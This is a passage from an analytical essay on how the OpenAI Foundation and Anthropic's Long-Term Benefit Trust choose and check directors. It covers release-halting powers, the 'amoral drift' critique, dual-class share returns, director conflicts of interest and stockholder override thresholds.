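It is doubtful that Anthropic's committee can halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for leaving such decisions to the board. If the board has no express right to decide on a release, a committee of that board is unlikely to have one. The board has general authority over the company and could order a delay at any time, but no known rule requires management to consult it before releasing a dangerous model.

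The earlier example of a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software would therefore go differently at Anthropic. Suppose management wants to release the model and the trustees think the risk is too high. The trustees would first have to learn of the plan, and selling access to a model is not among the known examples of actions that require notice. They could then ask for the test results and urge the board to wait. If all four Trust-elected seats were filled, those directors could outvote the other three and order a delay. If they sided with management, the trustees could replace them, subject to the extra approval for one seat.

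Anthropic's directors could consider the loss to stockholders when deciding a safety question, which OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to do. Anthropic's design therefore depends more on the trustees choosing directors who would give enough weight to the danger.

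## The objections to both designs

Some critics doubt that the power to choose directors can hold either company to its mission, particularly when both need so much capital. Others think the Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees have too much freedom with investors' money.

### Why choosing directors may be a weak form of control

A board can act only on the decisions that reach it. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release with Altman or someone he designates. No known rule at Anthropic requires the board to make that judgment either. The Foundation and the Trust therefore choose directors who supervise those making release decisions.

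Management also controls most of what directors know. Its staff test the models, write up the results and pick which problems to raise. Directors have other work (Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee, runs a drug company), and the trustees are even further from the company's daily work. Outsiders can't easily check on any of them. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure.

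Removing directors would be a clumsy tool even for well-informed trustees. It suits a single large dispute, such as whether to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. But a company could also become less careful through many small decisions, such as cutting a week of testing or moving a few researchers from safety to products, and none of these alone would justify replacing a director.

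The objection is weaker against OpenAI on safety matters, because the Foundation's committee can halt a release without replacing anyone. It applies more fully to Anthropic. Frazier called the selection of its five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Critics complained in 2024 that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic had acknowledged that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust, but hadn't said how large that supermajority had to be. This power could matter even if nobody used it, because trustees who expected stockholders to overrule them would avoid opposing them. Anthropic could have published the thresholds, or let an auditor read the trust agreement and report on it. The agreement was still private in October 2026, according to loops. The Trust has elected a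 majority of the board since the critics wrote, but electing directors whom stockholders are happy to accept doesn't show that it can act against their wishes.

Mowshowitz instead questions what the Trust is good for. He expects the founders to run Anthropic through their Class F share as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it afterwards. He also sees the Trust as a governance body, not an AI safety body. On this view, the Trust is mainly a succession plan. That is worth having, but Anthropic's 2023 case for the Trust was about catastrophic risks.

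### The drift toward profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their reasoning and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a company stays out of a profitable but harmful line of business, and a bidder who would enter it offers stockholders a premium for their shares. A small stockholder might give up $500 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But her shares have almost no chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, so if she refuses, she will probably lose the money and prevent nothing. If most stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who expect this enter the harmful business themselves to keep their company from becoming a target. Many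 directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize stockholder value.

Hart and Zingales suggest several defenses, including mission clauses in the charter, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these, and a hostile bidder could not win control of either board just by buying ordinary shares.

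*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues, however, that these defenses guard against the wrong people, because the greater threat comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees paid in stock and technology companies that both invest in an AI developer and supply its computing power. They want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also withhold labor or computing power that the company cannot operate without. In February 2024 a sale of OpenAI employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Altman said that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, its work "would be effectively paralyzed". When OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft and the board reinstated him, although stockholders had no vote on the matter.

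*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes similar pressure from investors who pay in stages and from founders a company depends on. Anthropic's spending commitments add to this pressure. Shortly before the company's share sale, Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. A company with obligations that large has to keep increasing its revenue, whoever elects its directors. Anthropic's listing also gives employees a public price for their shares, and Kahn expected the IPO to put increasing pressure on the structure.

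Better-designed pay might weaken the drift. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents, with an outside body like the Trust measuring the results. But such awards usually run for three years, and some of the risks may take decades to appear. Researchers could also take jobs at a competitor whose pay has no such conditions.

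Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, concluded after Altman's dismissal and return that inventive corporate structures would struggle to contain the profit motive. In passages that Board Agenda quotes from his article *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), he accepts that good governance can help for a while, but not as "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". If AI became uncontrollable, he thought, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes further and argues for public ownership.

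The evidence for drift is harder to judge than the theory. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability noted that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. That fits the theory, but the charter of OpenAI Group now has a binding rule on safety decisions that an ordinary PBC lacks. OpenAI still planned to give up nonprofit control when the *Harvard Law Review* chapter appeared, but it dropped the plan soon afterwards, so drift can be reversed. However, it did so under pressure from two attorneys general, which supports Tallarita's view that companies need a government behind their promises.

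### What investors give up

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School agree that the people who guard a company's mission may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They call these guardians "agents without principals". A company can pay an executive in stock and judge the results, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so the guardians have no financial reason to pursue the mission well. They also have no boss, because investors cannot replace them in the ordinary way.

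Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's license. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors did not get what they wanted either, because in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed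 to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will both hurt investors and defeat their own mission. They count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second case, since several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Anthropic is the only other company they found with the same built-in conflict, so the theory rests on two failures among three companies. It is also unclear how much of Unilever's loss came from the dispute, because Unilever sold many other products. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers.

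Other companies have operated without much trouble under foundations and trusts, but Fried and Reiter reply that those controllers have the same interests as investors. The Hershey Trust must look after its beneficiaries' finances, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends to support medical research. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, however, could require it to stop a lucrative project.

Even so, Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's directors will harm investors soon. Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company, and competitors have caught up, so restraint at OpenAI would achieve less. The drift theorists reach much the same conclusion by a different argument.

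Anthropic's public stockholders also object to the founders' voting power. The company warns in its prospectus that Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports share counts that imply the seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they all do so, they will keep 50.1% of the general vote with about 2% of the equity. But if a majority of the founders cannot agree, the public's votes decide how the founders' share of the vote is cast.

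At SpaceX, another extreme case, Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes but also about 42% of the claim on cash flows, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026). He would bear a large part of the loss from a bad decision, whereas Anthropic's founders would bear less and its trustees none.

### The record of companies with unequal votes

Finance researchers call a company "dual-class" if it has two or more classes of stock, usually so that founders can keep most of the votes after selling shares to the public. Investors have long objected to this on the principle of one share, one vote, but it has become common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 961 dual-class companies among 9,343 American IPOs from 1980 to 2025, or about 10%. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public were dual-class, including 15 of the 31 technology companies (48%).

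Ritter also measured the return from holding the shares for three years from the close of the first trading day. In the last column, he compares each company with others of similar size and ratio of accounting value to market value.

| IPOs from 1980 to 2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 |
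| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 |
| Other industries, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 |

Stockholders in dual-class technology companies have done well on average, although a few very successful companies can raise an average a lot. Outside technology, dual-class companies did only slightly better than single-class ones by the same comparison.

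These figures do not show that unequal votes caused the higher returns, since founders of promising companies are in a better position to insist on control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) describes research in which founder control was more common at younger companies with more valuable patents. The researchers suggest that founders use this control to commit a company to a long-term strategy.

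Investors may also pay less for shares that carry less power. *What's in a vote* (Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, 2008) found that dual-class companies traded at lower prices relative to their fundamentals, both at the IPO and for at least five years afterwards. Their later returns were not abnormally low, which is consistent with buyers having already received a discount. Dual-class companies also changed chief executives less often, which supports the complaint that unequal votes insulate leaders.

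Ritter's figures are not evidence of whether such structures protect a mission, because a company that abandoned its mission and made large profits would raise the average return. He also groups together all companies with more than one class of stock, so his figures don't show how companies perform when a body with no financial stake, like the Trust, holds votes.

### How the companies and their defenders reply

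Anthropic's basic answer to public investors is that it told them before the sale how little their votes would count, and they bought the shares anyway. After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers had asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, assured them that it could not, TIME reported.

The stockholders' power to override the trustees made that assurance more credible. The lawyers who designed the Trust called this power a failsafe and wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and recommend it to other companies, but concede it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. The critics of 2024 saw the same provision as the main reason to doubt the Trust.

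Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use an override when humanity was really at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. But this assumes that investors would recognize the danger, and in a real dispute they and the trustees might well disagree about whether there was any.

OpenAI cites the Foundation's safety committee in response to the charge of weak control. Aprill thinks the settlement with the attorneys general protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she worries about how many directors serve on both boards.

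Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* offers a broader defense, that legal design influences how directors frame a decision even when it does not dictate the result. It argues that Anthropic's structure makes it harder to present commercial expansion as part of the mission, while OpenAI has become an "income-generating for-profit", a business that a nonprofit controls for the money. Fried and Reiter instead classify OpenAI Group as a company that the Foundation controls for the sake of its mission. The Foundation has both a mission and a 26% stake, so its charter alone cannot show which will matter more to its directors.

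### The questions on which the positions part

Frazier's "gamble" objection and Fried and Reiter's "agents without principals" objection both depend on who the guardians are, so it matters who chooses them and what they stand to gain. An override can be a sensible failsafe or a way around the mission, depending on who holds it and how many votes it takes.

An outside body might also agree to give up its own powers, so the rules for amendment need separate attention. If the guardians neglect the mission without breaking those rules, the remaining protection is someone outside the company with the right and the means to enforce the mission. Testing the prediction of drift requires a record of what each company did when safety or the mission would have cost it money.

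## Who picks the directors and what they stand to gain

Eleven people govern the OpenAI Foundation, and nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company they oversee. Anthropic's Trust has four trustees and an empty fifth seat, and no trustee is a director of Anthropic.

### The Foundation's eleven directors

In mid-2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, seven of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July the OpenAI Foundation added two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. In September it added Paul Christiano to its own board only.

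| Foundation director | Role at OpenAI Group | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chair | Chief executive of Sierra, an AI startup |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | Technology investor |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Co-founder of the website Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Retired US Army general |
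| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | Infrastructure investor |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Lawyer and former Sony executive |
| David Vélez | Director | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank |
| Robin Vince | Director | Chief executive of the bank BNY |
| Zico Kolter | Nonvoting observer | Machine learning professor |
| Paul Christiano | Nonvoting observer | Alignment researcher and government adviser |

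*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the California memorandum, also counts two directors out of eleven who have no vote at OpenAI Group. The overlap was seven of eight directors at the recapitalization, nine of ten after the July appointments and nine of eleven from September, a net fall from 88% to 82%.

OpenAI had promised that within a year of the recapitalization, which closed on 28 October 2025, a second Foundation director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Christiano to this role on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had written that a director would "transition" to the role, which suggests that someone would give up a seat at OpenAI Group, but nobody did because Christiano came from outside.

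*OpenAI Report Card* describes this appointment as the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations move, since OpenAI was then facing criticism over its safety practices. Appointing a well-known safety researcher is good publicity whatever the motive, so a better test of the appointment is how much two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can do. If that board decides by simple majority, removing a director of OpenAI Group takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four more, all from people who sit on both boards.

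The July appointments also made it harder to dismiss Altman. OpenAI Group now has eight nonemployee directors instead of six. Under the two-thirds rule that emerged at the Musk trial, dismissing the chief executive now takes six of their votes, up from four, so any three of them can block it.

One advantage of the overlap is that directors on both boards learn about a problem at OpenAI Group as soon as its board does, whereas Anthropic's trustees may have to ask. But the two corporations sometimes have different interests. Suppose the Foundation wants to sell a tenth of its shares to pay for medical research while OpenAI Group is trying to sell new shares. The Foundation's sale could lower the price OpenAI Group gets. Nine of the eleven people deciding for the Foundation would also owe duties to OpenAI Group, and Taylor chairs both boards. In a letter to California's attorney general in May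 2026, the critics argued that this structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

A strong executive at the Foundation could argue its side separately. However, according to Inside Philanthropy, the Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had not named one by mid-year. It had hired a finance chief and a director of operations, who was an early OpenAI employee.

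Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as people who "largely defer to Altman". That judgment concerned the board at the time of the recapitalization, before the three newcomers joined. No published vote or decision since then shows a majority of the directors opposing him.

### Anthropic's trustees

Kahn names the four trustees in office after the latest appointment, in October 2026:

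- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The four remaining trustees make appointments by majority vote, so any two of them could block a new trustee.

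Cuéllar's move also complicates the claim that trustees are independent. He is a former California Supreme Court justice who joined the Trust in January and helped oversee Anthropic for about seven months before taking a senior job there.

The hire may not have been improper, and it gave the company an executive who understands the Trust. But trustees who think they might later work for Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its management. Governments have the same problem with regulators, and often make them wait before taking jobs in the industries they regulated. No known rule imposes a waiting period on Anthropic's trustees.

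### Who elected Anthropic's directors

loops worked out who had elected each member of Anthropic's board as of 7 October 2026, shortly before the IPO filing. Combined with the dates on which the Trust filled its seats, the list looks like this:

| Seat | Who elected the director | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings | The Trust | May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | The Trust, by inference | February 2026 |
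| Vas Narasimhan | The Trust | April 2026 |
| Vacant | The Trust, which had elected Jay Kreps in May 2024 | Kreps resigned in May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | Before the IPO |
| Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Before the IPO |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders, who were investors in earlier funding rounds | Before the IPO |

Since the IPO, a general vote of stockholders has filled the last three seats.

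Kreps's seat was probably still empty in early December 2026. It was empty on 7 October, more than four months after he left, and Anthropic had not announced a successor since. Anthropic would probably have announced a new director, as it did with Liddell and Narasimhan.

loops presumes that Kreps resigned because of a conflict of interest. If so, the vacancy illustrates a wider difficulty for the trustees. People who know enough about technology to supervise Anthropic often run companies that buy from it or compete with it, and Anthropic keeps entering new markets.

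The trustees could elect someone to the vacant seat themselves, unless it is the one seat that, on Zinner's reading of the prospectus, requires additional approval.

### What one empty seat does to a vote

A board normally acts by a majority of the directors present. When all seven directors vote, the four elected by the Trust can pass any ordinary motion even if the other three oppose it. If one Trust seat is empty, the Trust-elected directors have only three of six votes, which is not a majority.

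A tied motion normally fails, so a 3–3 split favors whichever side doesn't need the board to act. If management needs the board's approval to sign a contract that the three Trust-elected directors think is reckless, those directors can block it by voting no. But if management can release a model without the board's approval, the same three directors can't delay the release on their own, because their motion would fail on a tie.

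Anthropic's pre-IPO charter changed the first of these results. According to loops, the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. He could therefore have approved the contract over the objections of all three Trust-elected directors.

| Seats filled and rule for ties | Can the Trust-elected directors pass a motion alone? | Can they block one alone? |
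|---|---|---|
| Seven directors | Yes, 4–3 | Yes, 4–3 |
| Six directors, tied motions fail | No | Yes, 3–3 |
| Six directors, chief executive breaks ties | No | No, if he votes against them |

Under that charter, the Trust's directors had full control of the board, but a single vacancy let the chief executive defeat anything they tried to do. The example assumes that directors vote in two blocs, which real boards seldom do. Hastings or Razavi might well side with either group. But the Trust's majority was meant for rare, serious disputes, when blocs are most likely to form.

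Whether the tie-break survived the IPO is unclear. Anthropic had to amend its charter to create the Class F and Class E stock, and could have kept or dropped the rule. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) summarizes the voting rights of each class of stock and does not mention a tie-break. This is weak evidence that the rule was dropped, because a summary of stockholders' rights would normally omit a rule about directors' votes. Delaware law allows a company to give some directors more voting power than others only through its charter, so the new charter would settle the question.

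Even without a tie-break, the trustees can lose their majority of four directors out of seven if one Trust-elected director is ill or recused because of a conflict of interest. The vote can then split 3–3 even though every board seat is filled. The OpenAI Foundation does not have this problem because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group, so a vacancy there cannot give a majority to anyone else's appointees.

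### The controlled-company exemption

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave director nominations and executive pay to them. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. The usual reasoning is that a controlling stockholder can choose the board anyway and has enough money at stake to monitor management. Even in a controlled company, the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must be independent.

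KSL reported that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its Nominating and Governance Committee. This is odd because the Trust exists partly to make directors less dependent on management, yet its control of the board allows a senior manager to sit on the committee that considers new directors. The Trust also has no investment in the company, so half of the usual reason for the exemption doesn't apply.

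Her membership probably affects the choice of directors less than it appears to, because the trustees choose their own directors and the co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote, can normally decide who fills the other three seats, whatever the committee recommends. It matters more for the Trust, because the trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. If the committee were fully independent, the company could still comment on a candidate, but the comments would not come from one of the people the trustees are there to check.

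If OpenAI Group goes public, it would probably qualify for the same exemption, since the Foundation holds all the votes for directors. The California memorandum would limit the company's use of that exemption, because it separately requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent.

### The Foundation's $167 billion

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. These figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its holdings are almost certainly worth more now, because investors have valued the company more highly in 2026.

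The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The gap shows how much of the Foundation's future work depends on one company's share price. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its stake only in late October and could hardly have turned it into grants by December.

The rights to further shares presumably refer to the Foundation's warrant, a contract that entitles it to more equity if OpenAI Group does well enough. OpenAI says the Foundation receives significant additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the number grows with the price. The warrant pays nothing below that threshold. If the price rises twelvefold, the Foundation gets extra shares on top of a stake already worth twelve times as much.

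Ordinary shareholders gain from growth and lose from decline in the same proportion. A warrant like this one rewards only very large growth, and its holder loses nothing more if the price ends far below the threshold instead of just below it. Warrant holders therefore tend to gain when a company takes bigger risks, which is an awkward incentive for a body whose most important task is to stop the company from taking some of them. The ordinary shares, which make up most of the $167 billion, encourage caution instead, because a disaster would wipe out much of their value.

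The Foundation's directors own none of this money. It gives the Foundation a reason to want growth, but it gives the directors a personal reason only if they care about running a rich charity.

### Directors' and trustees' private interests

Some of the Foundation's directors also have money of their own at stake. *OpenAI Report Card* lists several cases, mostly from evidence in Musk's lawsuit:

- About two months after OpenAI signed the California memorandum, it agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, as does OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
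- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing, in which people with influence over OpenAI gain from its contracts. A U.S. House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

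Because of their well-documented stakes, some directors gain personally when OpenAI buys more chips or electricity, and it buys more of both when it grows faster. OpenAI nevertheless lists D'Angelo and Taylor as independent directors. The California memorandum allows this because it relies on OpenAI Group's own board to judge whether a relationship would compromise a director. The stakes do not show that OpenAI paid too much or that the directors concerned took part in the decisions. A director can handle a conflict properly by disclosing it and leaving the vote to others.

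Christiano's main outside tie is to the government. He advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models for the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part in the center's model evaluations or in any of its matters that concern OpenAI.

On paper, Anthropic's trustees have less of a financial conflict of interest. They hold no equity, as Anthropic repeated when it appointed Bernanke, and their pay does not rise with the share price, but it still comes from the company.

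An Anthropic-funded grant to a trustee's employer would also create a financial tie between the trustee and the company, even if the trustee owned no stock. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke all work at nonprofits that rely on donors. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was creating a Public Benefit Fund, which will support charities, among other things, and will receive 5% of the company's stock. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected for the IPO.

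Anthropic's charitable shares are in a fund separate from the Trust, which has the power to choose directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation has both the charitable shares and the power to choose directors.

### Should a mission's guardian own equity?

The Foundation's large stake in OpenAI gives it the money to oversee the company. It could hire its own engineers to test a model or lawyers to fight a long dispute with management, while Anthropic's trustees depend on Anthropic for pay, information and resources. The Foundation also has a reason to watch the company closely, because it would lose billions if the company were badly run. A part-time trustee who missed an important warning might be embarrassed but lose no money.

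A stake can also reassure investors. Fried and Reiter feared that guardians would be careless with other people's money, but the Foundation would bear about a quarter of any loss it caused. Taylor's argument about philanthropy also supports a stake, since a richer Foundation can do more for its mission through grants.

The objection is that when a safety decision costs OpenAI Group money, the Foundation that oversees it loses money too. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a model and OpenAI Group's value fell by 2%, the Foundation's ordinary shares would lose about $2.8 billion at end-of-2025 figures, nearly seventy times its grants that year. Directors could sincerely object that the halt had taken $2.8 billion away from medical research.

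That argument is harder to resist than an investor's complaint about lost profits, because it appeals to the mission. OpenAI Group's directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests in a safety decision, but someone could present the Foundation's loss as harm to the people its grants would have helped. Trustees with no financial stake could judge the danger of a release without considering what a delay would cost their own institution.

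The trustees' position is better for deciding whether to release a dangerous model. A guardian should have as little as possible to gain from a launch, and carelessness is easier to correct than a conflict of interest worth billions of dollars. The advantage is limited because the trustees don't make those decisions. They elect directors who don't have to meet the same standard, and the co-founders on the board own large amounts of stock.

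The Foundation could reduce its conflict without giving up control by gradually selling its ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere, so that its wealth would not depend on the company's next launch. Anthropic could answer the opposite complaint by giving the Trust a fixed cash budget for its own staff and experts. Management would be unable to withdraw the money, and its value would not follow the share price.

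## Who can overrule the Foundation or the Trust

OpenAI Group's other stockholders can remove some of the directors the Foundation appoints, but they can't choose the replacements. Anthropic's investors used to share a stronger power, which was to change the Trust itself over the trustees' objections. That power appears to have passed to the founders and employees at the IPO.

### Removing directors at OpenAI Group

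OpenAI Group's stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Under Not For Private Gain's interpretation of Article V of the charter, however, stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board, or three of its nine directors, in any twelve months.

The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote. Suppose every share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal. The other stockholders have 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about nine-tenths of their shares must support the removal. Holders of a little over 7% of the company could block it by voting with the Foundation or not voting. Removal gets easier as the Foundation's stake shrinks, because a smaller fraction of the other stockholders' shares is then needed.

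| Foundation's share of the votes | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% | 90% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 5% | 70% |

The Foundation therefore needs its ordinary shares to protect the directors it has appointed. Selling the shares would reduce its financial conflict of interest but make those directors easier to remove.

Removing directors achieves little by itself, because the Foundation alone can fill the empty seats. Suppose investors vote out three directors in March because they think those directors care too much about safety. The Foundation can replace them with people who hold the same views, and the investors must then wait a year before removing anyone else. After two rounds, the investors would have removed six people, and the Foundation's appointees would still hold all nine seats.

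OpenAI Group's stockholders also have no vote at the Foundation, so the people they removed would probably keep their seats on its board and could then help choose their own successors. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation too, so stockholders cannot remove its members or lift an order to halt a release.

The power still matters as a threat, and Not For Private Gain argues that any power of this kind weakens the Foundation's control. But the campaign also warns that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the business, their exclusive power of appointment would chiefly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

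### The puzzle of OpenAI's Class B stock

The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General suggests that Class B common stock also has some vote on directors. It requires the Foundation's written approval before OpenAI Group creates or issues stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors", but it lets the company issue Class B in an acquisition or similar deal, and authorize more Class B shares, without that approval. Neither exception would be necessary if Class B had no vote on directors.

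Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, took the clause to mean that the company could issue Class B stock but not let it vote, a reading the wording doesn't support.

Two readings could plausibly reconcile a Class B vote with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. Class B may vote only on removing directors, since Delaware law normally gives that power to the stockholders who can vote in their election. Or Class B may get a vote only if the Foundation gives up OpenAI's Class N stock. On either reading, the Foundation chooses every director today.

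The exception for acquisitions could still weaken the Foundation gradually. If OpenAI Group issued new Class B shares equal to a tenth of its existing stock to buy another company, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to about 23.6%. The other stockholders would then need 87% of their own votes to remove a director, down from 90%.

Investors cannot amend the charter on their own to let themselves fill board vacancies. Under the California memorandum, an amendment needs the Foundation's approval if it would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the rights of OpenAI's Class N stock, as this one plainly would. Delaware law also requires a company's board to approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's whole board.

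The arrangement seems to have lasted, since in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) still described the nonprofit's "sole power to appoint and power to remove" directors. So the other stockholders can disrupt the Foundation's choice of directors a few seats at a time, but they have no known way to take away its power to appoint them.

### Anthropic's supermajority safeguard

Anthropic's 2023 safeguard let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained board seats. Later accounts variously put the requirement at 75% of the vote, 85%, or separate majorities for different kinds of stock. All of these figures come from one definition in Anthropic's charter, the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes from the version in force in mid-2024. That version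 gave stockholders two alternative ways to meet the threshold, and both became harder in November 2025.

| | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Route 1, all three groups must approve:** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| **Route 2, all voting stock counted together** | 75% | 85% |

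Investors held the preferred stock, which they had bought in Anthropic's private funding rounds, including Series A, an early round. Both routes excluded non-voting preferred stock, and the second also excluded the Trust's Class T stock.

Under the first route, the founders and the investors could each block a change the other wanted. Holders of half the founders' voting stock could block a change before November 2025, and holders of just over a quarter could do so afterwards. The second route did not require the founders' approval as a group. A large enough coalition of investors could have used it against the founders' wishes, but only if the founders held no more than a quarter of the votes, or 15% after the threshold rose.

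Under the charter, the higher thresholds began one year after the last step of the Trust's phase-in. That step came in November 2024, so the thresholds began in November 2025. Without the early fundraising trigger, they would have begun in May 2028.

### The charter or the trust agreement?

These percentages look like the terms of the override that Anthropic described in 2023, but the charter used them for changes that also needed other approvals.

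Amending the charter's provisions on the Trust required the votes of at least 75% of the board, in addition to meeting the threshold. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, so two Trust-elected directors could block an amendment but one could not. The Trust had two from May 2025. On a board of seven, the same rule would require six votes.

The charter seems to have required the Trust's own agreement too. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a clause that apparently barred the company from disempowering the holder of Class T stock while the stock existed, and another that kept the stock in existence until the Trust chose to convert it. The paper's author thought this reading "seems crazy" given the stockholder thresholds, and suspected a misunderstanding.

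Two years later, loops read the charter the same way. The version in force in October 2026 had no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

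The best explanation of the evidence is that the trust agreement let stockholders overrule the trustees. If Anthropic described its safeguard accurately in 2023, stockholders could act without the trustees, but the charter did not let them. The trust agreement may have used the charter's 75% and 85% thresholds for an override, but no public document confirms this.

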